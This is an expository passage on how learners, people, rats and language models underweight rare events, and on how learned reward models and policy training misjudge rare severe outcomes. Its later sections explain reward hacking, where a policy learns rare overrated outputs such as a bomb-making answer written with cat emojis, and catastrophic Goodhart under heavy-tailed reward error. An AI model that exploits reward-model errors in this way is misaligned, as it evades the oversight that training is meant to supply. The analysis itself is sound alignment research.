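Suppose the payoffs and the averaging stay the same as before, but the robot now gives up the shortcut for good after its first accident. If the accident happens on run $N$, the robot's final estimate is $1 - 5{,}001/N$. The median robot has its accident on run 693 and ends with an estimate of −6.2. A robot that has its accident on run 10 ends with −499.1. Across all robots, the average final estimate is −33.6, more than eight times as bad as the true value of −4.001, and 63% of robots finish with an estimate below the true value.

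This pessimism does no harm on the shortcut, since −33.6 and −4.001 are both worse than the normal route's 0. But if the loss from an accident is only 500, the shortcut is worth +0.499 and the robot should take it. A robot that goes by its running average will abandon the shortcut if an accident happens in the first 500 runs, because the loss then outweighs all the earlier gains. This happens to 39% of robots. The normal route always yields 0, so they can't discover their mistake by taking it.

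Denrell (2024) proves that the negative bias remains even when learners keep trying the option that looks worse, only less often. He also finds it in Bayesian learners, which start from a prior belief and update it by the rules of probability. Most of them underestimate the expected value of an option, because reasoning carefully about the data they have doesn't make up for the data they chose not to collect.

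### Why rare gains and rare losses differ

A learner that has never experienced an option's rare loss overestimates the option, so it tends to keep choosing it and eventually experience the loss. If it has instead never experienced a rare gain, it underestimates the option and tends to avoid it, which makes it less likely to discover the gain.

The robot makes an average of 999 good runs on the shortcut before an accident stops it, and by the time it has learned from the accident it has lost 4,001 points. It gives accidents no weight until one happens, and then it probably gives them too much.

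The reversed route is worth about +4 per run because of its rare gain of 5,000, but 95% of robots see only small losses in their first 50 runs. A robot that then gives up on the route forgoes about 40,000 points over the next 10,000 deliveries, and its log contains no sign of a problem. If it instead keeps trying the route in 1% of its deliveries, it will take an average of 100,000 deliveries to see the gain. A few robots get the gain early and greatly overestimate the route, but they keep taking it, so their estimates fall towards the true value.

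A robot can correct for rare losses only if it can still learn after the accident. If the accident destroys the robot and its log, the surviving robots' logs contain only quick deliveries, no matter how many robots the shortcut has destroyed.

A learner that also sees the outcome of the option it didn't choose avoids the hot stove effect, because its choices no longer determine what it observes. It can still have too few observations. Several experiments on people use this setup to separate the two problems.

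### People who learn the odds by trying

In one of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's questions, people chose between losing 5 for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, a gamble that closely resembles the robot's shortcut. Erev reports in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that only 20% of them took the gamble. Unlike the robot, which has to discover the odds, these people had read them.

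Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when they learn about risks from experience rather than from a description, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Their opening example is a childhood vaccine that causes high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and seizures in about 1 in 14,000. Parents can read these figures. Doctors know them too, but few have seen either reaction among the many children they have vaccinated. Parents and doctors may well disagree about the vaccine even though neither group is wrong about the facts.

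The researchers recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa and took six problems from an earlier study by Barron and Erev. Each problem was a choice between two options, and each student worked on three problems. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unmarked buttons, and each click showed one payoff drawn at random from that button's option. These practice clicks cost nothing, and the students could make as many as they liked before choosing one button to play for real money.

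The table gives four of the problems and the share of students who chose the gamble that contained the rare event.

| Gamble | Alternative | Rare event | Chose gamble, odds described | Chose gamble, odds sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of −32 | −3 for certain | losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
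| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Students who sampled were more willing to accept a rare bad outcome and less interested in a rare good one. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if the sampling group gave rare events less weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

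The students sampled very little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button. Eighteen of the 25 students who faced a 10% chance of 32 never saw it. Overall, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Students who saw a rare gain less often than expected chose the gamble offering it 23% of the time, compared with 58% for the rest. For rare losses, the figures were 92% and 50%.

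The 78% figure makes the imbalance look larger than it is. An event with a 10% chance is expected to occur 0.7 times in seven clicks, so anyone who never sees it counts as having seen it less often than expected. The imbalance shrinks with more clicks. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each drew 20 times, 285 would see such an event exactly twice, as expected, while 323 would see it more often and 392 less often. These events are also far more common than the robot's accident. Someone who clicked seven times on a button with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss would have a 99% chance of never seeing the loss.

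Later clicks also mattered more. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. This reduces the influence of rare events even in long samples, because the last few results seldom include one.

### Whether it is only sampling error

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, thought the experiment's result was mainly statistical and revealed very little about psychology. A person may see a rare event less often than its probability implies, may misremember how often it came up, or may remember correctly and still give it too little weight. Only the last of these would contradict prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities extra weight. They obtained the original data and concluded that nearly all of the effect came from the outcomes people had seen.

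They illustrate this with a choice between two buttons, one with a 2.5% chance of paying 32 and the other with a 25% chance of paying 3. If 100 people try each button eight times, about 73 of them will see only zeros from the first and at least one 3 from the second, and will naturally choose the second. "Underweighting" is an odd description of that choice, because these people don't know that 32 is a possible payoff.

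Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates followed the observed frequencies closely, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory fitted 40% of choices with the true probabilities and 63% with the students' estimates. This supports their account but leaves 37% of choices unexplained. The estimates also had a typical error of six percentage points, which is small for an 80% chance but more than twice the size of a 2.5% chance.

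*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) gives a cleaner test of the gap between choices from experience and choices from description, because it removes sampling error. Each of 121 students in the Boston area first made a series of choices that located the point where a likely small prize and an unlikely large one seemed equally good. Some students then chose between two such gambles from a description. The others drew every ball, one at a time, from two boxes of 100, so they saw the whole distribution, and most of them recorded it with pencil and paper. They still chose the gamble with the rare large prize 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had read the odds.

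Barron and Ursino's second experiment also ruled out the hot stove effect, because participants saw the outcomes of both options after each choice. Twenty-four students made 100 choices between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20. They all saw the same sequence, with exactly 15 large losses. The students chose the gamble 74% of the time, which suggests that they gave the large loss too little weight. Yet when asked how likely that loss was in the next round, they gave an average estimate of 27%. At that probability the gamble loses 5.4 points per round on average, so by their own estimates they should have taken the certain loss.

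The order of the losses may explain part of this. Ten of the 15 large losses fell in the first 50 rounds and five in the last 50, so in the second half the gamble lost an average of 2 points per round and was the better choice. The students chose it 80% of the time in those rounds. Anyone going by recent results would have done the same, but that doesn't explain why the students thought a loss was so likely. Barron and Ursino say they have no clear explanation either.

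They accept that sampling error is enough to explain the 2004 results, and argue only that the gap can occur without it. Other findings they cite suggest that the type of task matters. One team found strong underweighting when people chose repeatedly, but not when they sampled first and chose once. Another found that the underweighting disappeared when people passively watched the samples instead of drawing them. So Fox and Hadar are probably right about most of the original experiment, but repeated choice seems to need a further explanation.

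### Small samples from a long memory

A person who has seen hundreds of outcomes may still consult only a few of them when making a choice. Erev works out how few would be enough to hide a rare event. Most samples of size $k$ will miss an event of probability $p$ if

$$(1-p)^k > 0.5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k < \frac{\log 0.5}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For an event with a 5% chance, this means any sample of 13 or fewer, and for the robot's accident, any sample of up to 692 runs.

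Even people who know the odds can come to underweight rare events. In another experiment that Erev describes, participants read that they could lose 1 for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. About half chose the gamble at first. After five rounds of feedback, they chose it 65% of the time, although the description was still true and five rounds are far too few to cast doubt on it.

People respond least to a rare loss or gain about three rounds after it happens, and most 11 to 16 rounds after. This wavy recency effect, as Erev and his co-workers call it, doesn't fit the simplest explanation, that people remember only the latest results. The researchers think it comes from a search for patterns, in which people look back for moments when the last few outcomes were similar and choose whatever worked best then. In a game with a 10% chance of losing 10 and a gain of 1 otherwise, a player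 in round 64 who has just seen three gains can look back on about 44 similar moments. If one of the last three outcomes was a loss, there are fewer than five. So just after a loss the player would rely on a very small sample, which is likely to contain no further loss.

Many learning machines have a simpler form of short memory because they move their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, so old payoffs gradually fade. If the fraction is 1% and the robot values the shortcut at +1 when an accident happens, the estimate drops to −49.0. If the robot keeps receiving other robots' results from the shortcut, 390 runs without an accident are enough to make the estimate positive again, and the chance that the next 390 runs are all accident-free is 68%. If it receives no such results, the estimate stays at −49.0. More data would correct ordinary sampling error, but a robot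 that keeps receiving results would go on forgetting accidents however long it operated.

### Rats that had already met the extreme loss

An experiment on rats shows that animals can learn from experience to take rare events seriously. Twenty rats each made about 6,000 choices among four holes over 41 sessions. Poking a hole brought either sugar pellets or a time-out during which the rat could earn nothing. Two of the holes could lead to a 240-second time-out, and two could deliver 80 pellets. Each of these outcomes occurred in fewer than 1% of choices. To avoid the 240-second time-out, a rat had to accept ordinary time-outs of 6 or 12 seconds instead of 3 or 9.

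Thirteen of the 20 rats avoided the dangerous holes almost completely but pursued the jackpot only part of the time. After a 240-second time-out, the rats moved further towards safety over their next ten choices, whereas a jackpot made no clear difference. The researchers fitted reinforcement-learning models to each rat's choices. For 17 rats, the best model gave extreme outcomes a separate weight, in addition to any effect they had on the running average of payoffs.

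Training may help explain why the rats appear to have done the opposite of what the students did. Every rat met both extreme outcomes at least four times during training, whereas the main obstacle in the students' experiment was that many people never met the rare event. The extreme outcomes were also far larger relative to the ordinary ones. And the researchers had assigned each rat's favourite hole to the option that avoided long time-outs and could yield jackpots, which may have made the rats look more prudent than they were. The experiment does suggest that a rare loss can have a strong and lasting influence once an animal has met it a few times.

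### Language models that choose from a record

Language models can take part in the same experiments, with the results of earlier rounds supplied as text. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran 100-round games with 110 people and two small, inexpensive models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. After each round, every player saw what both options had paid. In one game, the safe option paid 0 and the risky one paid +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, averaging −0.1. People chose the risky option 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and how it received its history. In the mirror-image game, the risky option paid +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. People chose it 28% of the time, and the models 14% to 49%.

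By these totals, the models underweight rare events much as people do, and mostly a little more, but their round-by-round choices are very different. After a loss of 10, the models nearly always avoided the risky option for one round, then returned to it. They did not show the wavy pattern. A rule that picks whichever option paid more in the previous round matched between 78% and 91% of their choices, compared with 67% of people's. A player who follows this rule takes the risky option in about 90% of rounds, however large the rare loss is, because that option pays more in 90% of rounds.

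The models did this even when every prompt listed the complete history, from which they could have worked out the average payoffs. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that models trained to predict the next word may learn to rely on the most recent text, but they didn't test this. The games are also a lenient test because the two options are close in value. After 100 rounds, the risky option in the first game has the higher average payoff so far in about 45% of histories, so someone who remembered every payoff would often choose it too.

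Newer models that reason before answering do better with a written record. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, with either stated probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They compared the answers with those of an agent that always maximizes expected payoff. The leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed close to this agent, and switching from stated odds to a list changed their choices only moderately. Models built mainly for conversation and most of the open-weight reasoning models moved much further away from it when given a list. Comparisons between related open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

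A list can also misrepresent the odds. In one of the paper's illustrations, a 70% chance of winning appears as 15 wins in 20 tries, so a model that uses the list correctly should act as if the chance were closer to 75%. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from unrepresentative samples rather than from errors in how the models use them. Many of the models came closer to maximizing expected payoff when the list had 100 entries.

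Ge and colleagues used three pairs of gambles and didn't look at rare events separately, so their results can't show how reasoning models would treat an accident that appears once in a long record. A list of 100 runs of the robot's shortcut would contain no accident 90% of the time. A model that correctly averaged an accident-free list would value the shortcut at +1 and take it.

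## How learned reward models score outcomes they have rarely seen

So far, we have assumed that an accident scores −5,000 for the robot. When scores come from human judgement, a reward model has to estimate that score, usually from comparisons between pairs of outcomes. Comparisons quickly establish that an accident is worse than a slow delivery, but they contain very little information about how much worse. The robot needs that information to decide whether to take the shortcut.

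### Scores from comparisons

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one outcome to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of outcome $A$. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of judgements favour $A$, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Lukas, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a summary of a 2025 conference paper, describes how developers apply the formula to chatbots. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks one, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce

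$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

averaged over all comparisons. This pushes the two scores apart until the predicted percentages match the observed ones.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change its predictions. A difference of one point means that 73 judgements in 100 favour the higher-scored outcome. The unit therefore depends on inconsistency in people's judgements, and the scores would have no unit if everyone always agreed.

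### Why a gap of 6 looks like a gap of 5,000

When people compare the accident with the normal route, about 1 judgement in 400 will favour the accident if the gap is 6, and none ever will if it is 5,000. Even with a gap of 6, a batch of 100 comparisons would unanimously favour the normal route 78% of the time. To tell a gap of $g$ from a much larger one, a developer needs roughly $e^g$ comparisons. The shortcut stops being worthwhile when the loss reaches 999, and confirming a gap that size would take about $10^{434}$ comparisons.

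When the judgements are unanimous, the formula fits better the wider the gap becomes, so the data place no upper limit on it. The limit often comes from regularisation, a penalty that developers add to discourage extreme scores. With a penalty of $0.02\,g^2$ on the summed loss, the best-fitting gap is about 6 for 100 unanimous comparisons and about 10 for 10,000. A hundred times as much data widens the gap by only about two thirds, and neither figure measures how bad the accident is.

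Careless labelling has the same effect. If people press the wrong button once in 400 comparisons, the fitted reward gap is about 6 whether the accident scratches the paint or kills someone. A robot that scores the accident at −6 values the shortcut at +0.993, so it takes the shortcut.

A developer could try to reach 5,000 by adding up the gaps in a long series of outcomes, each slightly worse than the last, so that people disagree about every neighbouring pair. This takes thousands of intermediate outcomes, and it assumes that 73% agreement marks the same difference in badness everywhere on the scale. People can probably tell one broken parcel from two more reliably than 1,001 from 1,002, although the extra parcel costs just as much.

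Transforming scores can also change their severity without changing any ranking. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by raising a reward model's scores to a power and keeping their signs. With a power of 8, scores of 1 and 0 stay the same and −3 becomes −6,561. If those were the scores of the quick delivery, the normal route and the accident, the shortcut's value would fall from +0.996 to −5.562.

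### What choices between gambles add

Gambles solve this problem in principle, because their probabilities supply a scale. The continuity condition, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) includes among its tests of language models, guarantees a point of indifference, so a developer can ask at what probability $p$ of an accident a person would find the shortcut exactly as good as the normal route. If a quick delivery is worth 1 and an accident costs $L$, indifference means

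$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times L = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad L = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Someone who is indifferent at 1 in 7 puts the loss at 6, and someone indifferent at 1 in 5,001 puts it at 5,000.

The developer doesn't need to find the exact point of indifference. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) applies the same S-shaped curve to differences in expected utility between gambles. With one point of expected utility as the unit and an accident probability of 0.001, 73% of judgements should favour the shortcut if the loss is 6, but only 2% if it is 5,000. A dozen judgements would usually be enough to tell these two losses apart.

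This works only if people weight the probability correctly. Suppose they regard the accident as a loss of 5,000 but weight its probability as cumulative prospect theory predicts, with Kahneman and Tversky's estimates. They would then be indifferent at an accident probability of about 1 in 230,000, and a developer who assumed expected utility would record a loss of 230,000. The robot would still avoid the shortcut, but it would also refuse many risks that are worth taking.

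Intermediate outcomes can remove the need to ask about tiny probabilities. If a guaranteed loss is as bad as a 10% chance of the accident and a 90% chance of nothing, it is worth −500. Two more steps of the same kind lead to losses worth −50 and −5, and the last of these balances the quick delivery at a probability of 1 in 6, so no question involves a probability below 10%. But errors multiply along the chain, and four answers that are each too high by half would make the accident look five times as bad as it is.

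### Utilities elicited from language models

Researchers have put comparisons of this kind to language models themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean $\mu$ with its own spread $\sigma$:

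$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$. These preferences belong to the models that answer users, and Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing them with the reward models that developers use in training. The problem of severity is the same for both.

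Their fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. If the asteroid is at −3, a splendid outcome at 3 and an indifferent one at 0, an agent that took these numbers literally would accept a gamble with a 50% chance of the asteroid and a 50% chance of the splendid outcome. It is hard to believe that a model would choose this. The numbers probably measure how reliably the model prefers one outcome to another, and so can't be relied on to weigh risks.

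The researchers included gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They estimated the utility of each gamble from a model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. This was also true for events whose probabilities the model had to estimate, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028.

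This is good evidence that larger models treat gambles roughly as expected utility requires, but it hardly shows how they treat rare events. On a scale six points wide, a model that ignored a 1-in-1,000 outcome would misvalue the gamble by at most 0.006 points, which is too little to notice in an average error over many gambles.

Another part of the study suggests a better way to measure severity. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues take the first pattern as a sign of indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into an even split. Someone could estimate the severity a model assigns to an accident by varying the accident's probability, instead of the sum of money, until the model is indifferent.

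Later work supports the rankings of outcomes more than the fitted utility values. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices, but it also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models' preferences among countries shift with the deployment setting, although Mazeika and colleagues had found their utilities stable across changes in language, wording and option labels. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) measures preferences in dollars, which would also fix severity, and concludes that models' answers about flights, apartments and hotel rooms don't fit a single scale.

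Studies that directly estimate probability weights disagree. Ge and colleagues fitted a weighting parameter $\gamma$ that equals 1 when probabilities are undistorted and falls below 1 when small ones get too much weight. For stated odds, the estimates for most leading models were between 0.80 and 0.89, close to the human estimate of 0.79. The estimate for GPT-4.1 was 2.17, which implies too little weight on small probabilities, although the fit was poor. Under an alternative version of the fitted model, the human estimate was 0.13, so the data evidently don't determine $\gamma$ very well.

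Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, finds that prospect theory often predicts models' choices, depending on the scenario. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) finds that the theory fits larger models better than smaller ones and hardly fits some models at all. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that neither prospect theory nor expected utility describes the choices of one small model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

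### Small average errors and large rare ones

Even if people could accurately convey how severe an accident is, a reward model might not learn it. Developers usually judge a reward model by its average performance on data that resemble its training data. A test set of 2,000 comparisons might include two that involve an accident, and a reward model that gets only those two wrong would still be 99.9% accurate.

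Lukas and five co-authors prove how much damage such errors can do. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model with an average error below $\varepsilon$ on it leads to a policy with regret below $L$. They measure error as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1.

Their first result is that if the data give every possible transition some positive probability, a small enough $\varepsilon$ always makes them safe. However, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to the smallest probability in the data. The robot example shows why. A reward model that scores accidents like quick deliveries is wrong by the whole range of 5,001 points, but only in 0.1% of runs, so its average error is 0.1% of the range. A developer who accepts any error below 1% would accept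 this model, and a policy trained on it would take the shortcut every time.

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, however, a data set is unsafe whenever it hardly covers the actions of some high-regret policy, because a reward model could then give those actions enormous scores while barely increasing its average error. If there are many high-regret policies and no two ever take the same action in the same state, no data set is safe. With 101 such policies, at least one policy's actions must make up less than 1% of the data, however the developer distributes it.

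Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. That style is so rare in the training data that a reward model could score it highly and still have a low average error, and the policy could then learn to use it. Penalizing the policy for departing from the original language model, the usual precaution, doesn't remove the problem. The proof for this case requires that the original model can produce every answer, and that for every prompt there is a bad answer it is sufficiently unlikely to write. Both conditions seem realistic for language models, which concentrate nearly all their probability on a small share of possible replies.

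These worst-case results establish that a harmful reward model with a low average error exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Neural networks often generalise better than the worst case allows, and a network that has learned to penalise bomb-making instructions in ten languages may well penalise them in an eleventh. There is less reason for optimism about severity, because comparisons provide no evidence that the accident is worth −5,000, however well the network generalises from them.

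### Rare answers that score too high

The robot's reward model penalizes a bad chance outcome too lightly. In the cat emoji example, the policy shifts towards the outputs that the reward model overrates. Training favours high scores, so an overrated output that is rare at first can become common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two possible outputs in which training on a reward that looks predictive in the data lowers the rate at which people accept the results.

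The standard defence is the penalty just mentioned. Developers train the policy to maximise its average score minus a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log \frac{P}{Q}\right],$$

which measures how far the new policy's distribution of answers $P$ has moved from the original model's distribution $Q$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) asks when this is enough. It splits the learned score into the true utility of an answer and an error, and the result depends on the tail of the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

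If the scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. Such a policy produces an answer with an extremely high score, but only very rarely. Suppose the original model's chance of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, which is heavy-tailed. The table shows three ways to raise the average score by about 100 points. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, an alternative to the KL divergence.

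| New policy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer scores above 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 answer in 10,000 scores above 1 million | 0.10 | 982 |
| 1 answer in 1,000,000 scores above 100 million | 0.01 | 9,972 |

The policy can raise the score with the smallest KL penalty by using the rarest answers. It then changes only one answer in a million, so if true utility is light-tailed, its average barely changes. The paper calls this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the chance of a score above $t$ were instead $e^{-t}$, which is light-tailed, all three routes would incur a KL penalty of about 100, and using the rare answers would not reduce it.

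A more hopeful theorem covers errors that are light-tailed and independent of true utility. If true utility is also light-tailed, developers can raise it as high as they like by relaxing the penalty. Independence is a strong condition, and the paper acknowledges that real reward models seem to violate it. The paper also notes that training won't necessarily find the policies in the negative theorem, since they are only one family among those with high scores, and that bounding the score, for example by clipping it, rules them out.

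To see which case applies, the researchers tested two open reward models of the time, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used the Pythia-based model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Both sets of scores looked approximately normal, hence light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear because of an outlier. The researchers also searched for token sequences with high scores, but the best they found scored only modestly. The original model was so unlikely to write these sequences that selecting its better ordinary answers would have raised the score more for the same KL divergence.

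These measurements are reassuring about ordinary text, but they cover little of the tail. An answer that the original model writes once in 16,000 attempts has a 37% chance of never appearing in 16,000 samples, and the table's most profitable answers are rarer than that by thousands of orders of magnitude. The scores also combine true utility with error, so a light tail in the scores only suggests a light tail in the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that too much training against a small reward model lowers true performance. Light-tailed error that was independent of true utility would have prevented this, so the most likely explanation, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is that high errors tend to occur in bad answers.

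Later research has mostly worked on the penalty. Zhang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{\alpha}\right], \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

which grows quickly when the new policy makes a rare answer much more likely than it was. They prove that at a fixed Rényi divergence the average score can rise only by a limited amount, for all tails that shrink at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. The tail in the table, with $\theta = 1/2$, is one of these. They also show that choosing the best of $n$ answers is fairly safe, because the top score grows only like $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. In the table's example, the best of 1,000 answers would score about 48, far from the millions that make rare answers profitable.

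They had to create heavy tails artificially for their experiments, since they too found that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a small language model against scores raised to powers of up to 10. Under the KL penalty, the training score and the score from a stronger reward model stopped rising together, whereas higher-order Rényi penalties kept them more closely aligned. Adding heavy-tailed noise instead produced the same pattern. These results confirm the mechanism, but the stronger model used to measure true quality was itself a learned reward model, and they tested on only 128 prompts, too few to show what happens in rare cases.

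It is still hard to tell whether a given reward model's error is heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) leaves open how best to infer the tail from a sample. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption from the theory, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes using the tail's calibration as a warning sign when a system picks the best of several answers.

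### Retraining the parts that handle rare cases

*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes to repair the reward model itself, whereas the Rényi penalty limits the damage from a faulty score without changing the score. The proposal draws on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying circuits, groups of neurons that do a particular job. In earlier work, Liu found that language models have scattered neurons that specialise in rare words. Liu assumes that reward models likewise have circuits for rare preferences, and that these are unreliable because they get so little training.

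The method first compares each neuron's average activity on rare and common inputs. It groups neurons that become active together on rare inputs into circuits, then alters their activity to check that the score depends on them. It then rates each circuit's vulnerability by how consistently it responds to similar inputs, how much small disturbances change the score, and how many rare inputs activate it. Developers would then generate new examples that activate the most vulnerable circuits, penalise erratic activity, gradually give rare examples more weight in training, and combine several reward models.

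Liu's position paper includes no experiments, and its central assumption is a hypothesis, since a circuit for rare words may not have a counterpart for rare preferences. The paper also describes high consistency as a sign of weakness, but its rating formula treats it as a strength. The penalty on erratic activity applies across all rare inputs, so it could push a circuit to respond the same way to a scratched door and a fatal collision, making the severity problem worse.

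Unlike ordinary comparison training, the proposal trains on a target score for each new example, so a developer who knew that an accident was worth −5,000 could enter that number directly. Someone would first have to obtain the number, for instance from choices between gambles.

The method also needs rare examples to find the circuits and correct them. In Liu's bound on the error for rare inputs, one term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rare training examples. That term is ten times as large with ten accidents in the data as with 1,000, and the bound is infinite with none.

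## How policy training weakens the signal from rare events

Suppose developers have repaired the reward model so that it scores an accident at exactly −5,000. Training can still produce a robot that takes the shortcut, even if its data includes accidents, because most batches of training runs contain no accident and engineers often shrink extreme rewards to keep training stable.

### Learning from small batches

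A policy network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient gives how much expected return would change with a small increase in each parameter. Computing it exactly would require averaging over every possible run, so training estimates it from a batch of runs and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the estimate.

A robot's policy might have one parameter, which sets its chance of taking the shortcut through an S-shaped curve. When that chance is one half, each quick delivery contributes +0.5 to the gradient estimate, each accident −2,500 and each run on the normal route 0. The average is −1.00, so the true gradient points away from the shortcut. But 97% of batches of 64 runs contain no accident, and their estimates average +0.25, which points towards it. A batch with one accident gives about −39. Most training steps therefore make the shortcut slightly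 more likely, and an occasional, much larger step makes it less likely.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove a theorem about this kind of noise. Let $Y$ be what one data point contributes to the estimate for one parameter. Let $B$ be the rare events that matter for safety, $P$ their probability, and $A$ everything else. Liu and Feng compare the usual average of $Y$ over a batch with an average that counts every data point in $A$ as zero. They assume that

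$$\mathbb{E}[Y\,\mathbf{1}_A] = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[Y^2\,\mathbf{1}_B] = P\;\mathbb{E}[Y^2].$$

The first assumption means that the ordinary data points cancel out on average. The second means that a rare event's squared contribution is, on average, the same as anyone else's. Both averages then give the right gradient in the long run, but

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all data}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{P}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{rare events only}).$$

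To prove this, let $\mu$ be the true gradient. A single data point has variance $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2$ when all events count and $P\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]-\mu^2$ when only rare events count. The second variance is at most $P$ times the first.

Liu and Feng describe the growth in variance as exponential, which is true only on their scale. They measure rarity as $r = -\log_{10} P$, so the growth factor is $10^r$, which equals $1/P$ and doubles when the probability halves. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a rarity of 3 and a factor of 1,000, while an event with a probability of 1 in a million has a rarity of 6 and a factor of a million.

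The theorem also concerns a ratio between two variances, so the variance of the usual estimate needn't grow at all. Liu and Feng acknowledge that it grows only if the variance of the rare-only estimate doesn't shrink too fast, and under their second assumption that variance may well shrink. The more dependable conclusion is about signal and noise, which their earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), also discusses. If $P$ falls tenfold and individual contributions stay the same size, the true gradient also falls tenfold, while the noise in the usual estimate hardly changes. Training then needs about 100 times as much data to detect the gradient, or ten times as much if the estimate counts only rare events.

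Neither assumption holds for the delivery robot. Its quick deliveries don't cancel out, and an accident contributes 5,000 times as much as a quick delivery. When the robot takes the shortcut half the time, 1 in 2,000 of its runs has an accident, so under the theorem, counting only accidents would reduce the variance 2,000-fold. It actually reduces the variance by 0.02%. Nearly all the variance comes from whether a batch includes an accident, and only more accidents per batch would reduce it.

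A self-driving car fits the theorem better. American drivers crash about twice per million miles, according to the 2022 version, and the uneventful miles in between add noise to the gradient but little information about how to avoid a crash. Engineers still have to decide what belongs in $B$. It has to include more than crashes, because the car also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing.

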